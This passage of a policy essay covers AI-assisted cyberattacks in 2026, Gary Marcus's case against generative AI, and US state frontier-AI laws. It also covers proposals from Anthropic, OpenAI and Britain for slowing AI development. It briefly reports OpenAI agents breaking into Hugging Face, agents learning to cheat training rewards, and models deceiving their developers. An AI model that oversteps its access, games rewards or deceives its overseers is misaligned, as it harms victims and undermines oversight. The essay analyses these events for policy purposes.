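These figures probably exaggerate the rise. The firms sell protection against hackers, and they compared October with different periods. Requests for help can also grow faster than attacks. If every victim has to call three firms to find one with time, 100 attacks produce 300 requests. Rapid7's figures suggest that much of the increase was in minor intrusions. Still, most of the firms saw a rise, and some counted incidents rather than calls.

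It is harder to say how much of this was caused by AI. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public database, lists attacks with reported or credibly suspected AI use. By 17 November, it had 80 entries for 2025 and 177 for 2026. AI reportedly carried out part of the attack itself in 13 of the 2025 cases (16 percent) and 79 of the 2026 cases (45 percent). The database counts published reports, so some of the growth may come from journalists and security firms looking harder. It lists only about half of all its entries since 2023 as confirmed.

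In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote on 29 October that friendly researchers had carried out most of the important hacks so far, including one that got into Anthropic's internal Slack messages. He expected this luck to run out. On the same day, thieves stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

Neither Mowshowitz nor the Reuters survey mentions a death, but an AI-assisted attack may already have contributed to one that no investigator will ever attribute to it. The ransomware attacks that McGlave and colleagues studied hit American hospitals about once a month and killed, on average, less than one Medicare patient each. At that rate, doubling the attacks in a month would add less than one death, too few to show up in any statistics.

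### More harm than good?

On 24 October, in the middle of the hacks, Marcus (2026) returned in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* to a question he had debated publicly in March 2023. He listed the harms: fake pornography of real people, phishing, disinformation, people handing their thinking over to machines, surveillance, and the use of artists' and writers' work without payment. He conceded that the effect on jobs had been milder than some people expected. He then added the hacks to the list, and thought "Code red" was the right description of them.

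On the other side, Marcus mentioned friends who had got a lot out of AI, mainly for writing code. But he also cited Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, who had argued that many of the expected benefits were not appearing. Marcus concluded that it was "not hard to make the argument" that generative AI had so far been a net detriment to society.

The post supports nothing firmer than this cautious verdict. Marcus gave no common measure for the items on his list, so a reader cannot weigh the harm to phishing victims against the time saved by programmers. His list of harms includes no deaths, although he had been writing about a chatbot and a suicide since 2023. His list of benefits leaves out the hundreds of millions of people who choose to use ChatGPT every week. Their choice is some evidence that they find it useful, but it does not account for harm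 to other people, such as the owner of a hacked website.

The balance may also change over time. Marcus quoted Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who expected the attacks to get a lot worse and told security chiefs that they needed to hold on for about 18 months. Defenders can hope for relief because old software contains a limited number of serious flaws, which AI helps to find and repair. But programmers keep writing new software, and repairs don't help an organization that never installs them.

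By 13 November, Marcus was writing mainly about money. He thought the AI bubble was bursting and admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. He also wrote that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code had caused that month's Microsoft outage. Microsoft later said AI was not the cause.

### What Washington did

Trump's Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, gave its officials no new legal power over AI companies. In November, Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026) quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later, on 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). The two statements are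 compatible if he favors narrow rules against particular dangers, but by early December he had not proposed any binding rules for frontier developers.

CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, in an investigation that began over the summer. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios, and Anthropic warned that the investigation might force it to change how it designs its models.

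To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The second part should be easy to prove, because bystanders cannot avoid an agent they have never heard of. The others are harder, since the summer's attacks mostly hit companies rather than consumers. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind, but it can seek an order that binds the company for many years and fine the company for breaking it.

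On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, for which the company already faced a private class action. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Foreseeability matters because courts generally hold a careless company responsible only for the kind of harm it could have expected. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' strange behavior in late May, which should help California's argument.

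Marcus had called liability "pointless" without rules for AI. But in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?* (2026), published on 13 October, he called liability "a major new issue" for the companies and a reason to doubt their enormous valuations. If he was right, lawsuits were putting pressure on the companies before Congress had passed any new rules.

Senator Josh Hawley had been working on such rules with Democrats for three years. In September 2023, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal published a framework under which an independent body would license and audit developers of advanced models. People harmed by AI could sue the companies, and Section 230 would not protect them from those suits. The framework was close to what Marcus had asked for that summer.

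Parts of the framework became bills. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before release, and would fine those who did not at least $1 million a day. That month, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin also introduced a bill that would let people sue AI developers under federal law for defective products. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

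Voters seemed to be ahead of Congress. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 percent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In one, a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Marcus thinks people should be less concerned about that risk.

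The polls show unease about AI rather than support for a particular law. People who think AI is moving too fast may be worried about their jobs, their children's homework or their electricity bills, and an audit of OpenAI's sandboxes would not address any of these concerns.

### Three state laws

With Congress stuck, states wrote the first binding American rules for frontier developers.

**California's SB 53** has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model they release, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks they see in using their models internally. The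 law protects employees who report dangers. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers, again those with over $500 million in revenue, must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and $3 million for later ones. The state is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to assess the companies and publish annual reports.

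**Illinois's SB 315**, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls this the first such requirement in any state in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

These laws meet some of Marcus's demands better than others.

| What Marcus asks for | Nearest American law | What is still missing |
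|---|---|---|
| Review before release | California makes developers publish a report on each new model | Nobody outside the company has to approve the model |
| Independent audit | Illinois, every year from 2028 | A national requirement, and any audit before 2028 |
| Incident reporting | California within 15 days; New York within 72 hours from 2027 | A national system, and reports of most near misses |
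| Liability | General state laws on negligence, defective products and consumer protection | A federal law written for harm caused by AI |
| A dedicated agency | New York's new office | A national agency with the power to license or stop a product |

No American law yet requires the outside review before release that Marcus demanded. The country also has no national AI agency, which he had considered the most important of his proposals.

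The reporting rules are also narrower than they look. In California, loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. An incident can also qualify if it causes catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. As far as anyone knows, the break-in at Hugging Face killed or injured no one and did not cause damage on that scale. It might still qualify under a separate clause on models that deceive their own developer, but lawyers could dispute that at length. The false tip in Philadelphia almost certainly would not qualify. A regulator could learn from near misses like these before anyone dies.

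A deadline also helps little if a company doesn't know what its agents are doing. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents and went public the next day, so better monitoring would have saved more time than a shorter deadline.

The fines are small for companies of this size, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any developer above the $500 million threshold. Publishing a framework may have more effect than the fine, because plaintiffs and the FTC can use a company's broken written promises against it.

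The federal government could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but a judge could strike one down, and Congress could replace all three with a weaker national standard.

### New promises in November

On 30 November, leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a new idea for slowing down. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment work. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

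The pause in releases comes closest to what Marcus asked for on 10 October, although it leaves existing agents on the market. The training delay may achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, and its rivals can keep training. The extra time could still be valuable if Anthropic uses it to repair its security.

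Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit, and the limits would change over time. As a yardstick, they suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then

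perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Marcus has long described language models as autocomplete, and a speed limit based on perplexity would depend on how well a model predicts the next word.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to cooperate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on perplexity would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. That is a serious drawback, since OpenAI's agents had already learned from training rewards to look for ways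 to cheat, and a limit on perplexity would not have stopped them.

On the day of the two companies' announcements, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

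Marcus also wants independent checks and disclosure, and since 2023 he has wanted an international agency to coordinate national rules. The compact is still a proposal and would need support from governments that disagree about regulation, including Trump's. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). This order could keep countries' rules consistent, but could also leave British companies without binding rules during the negotiations.
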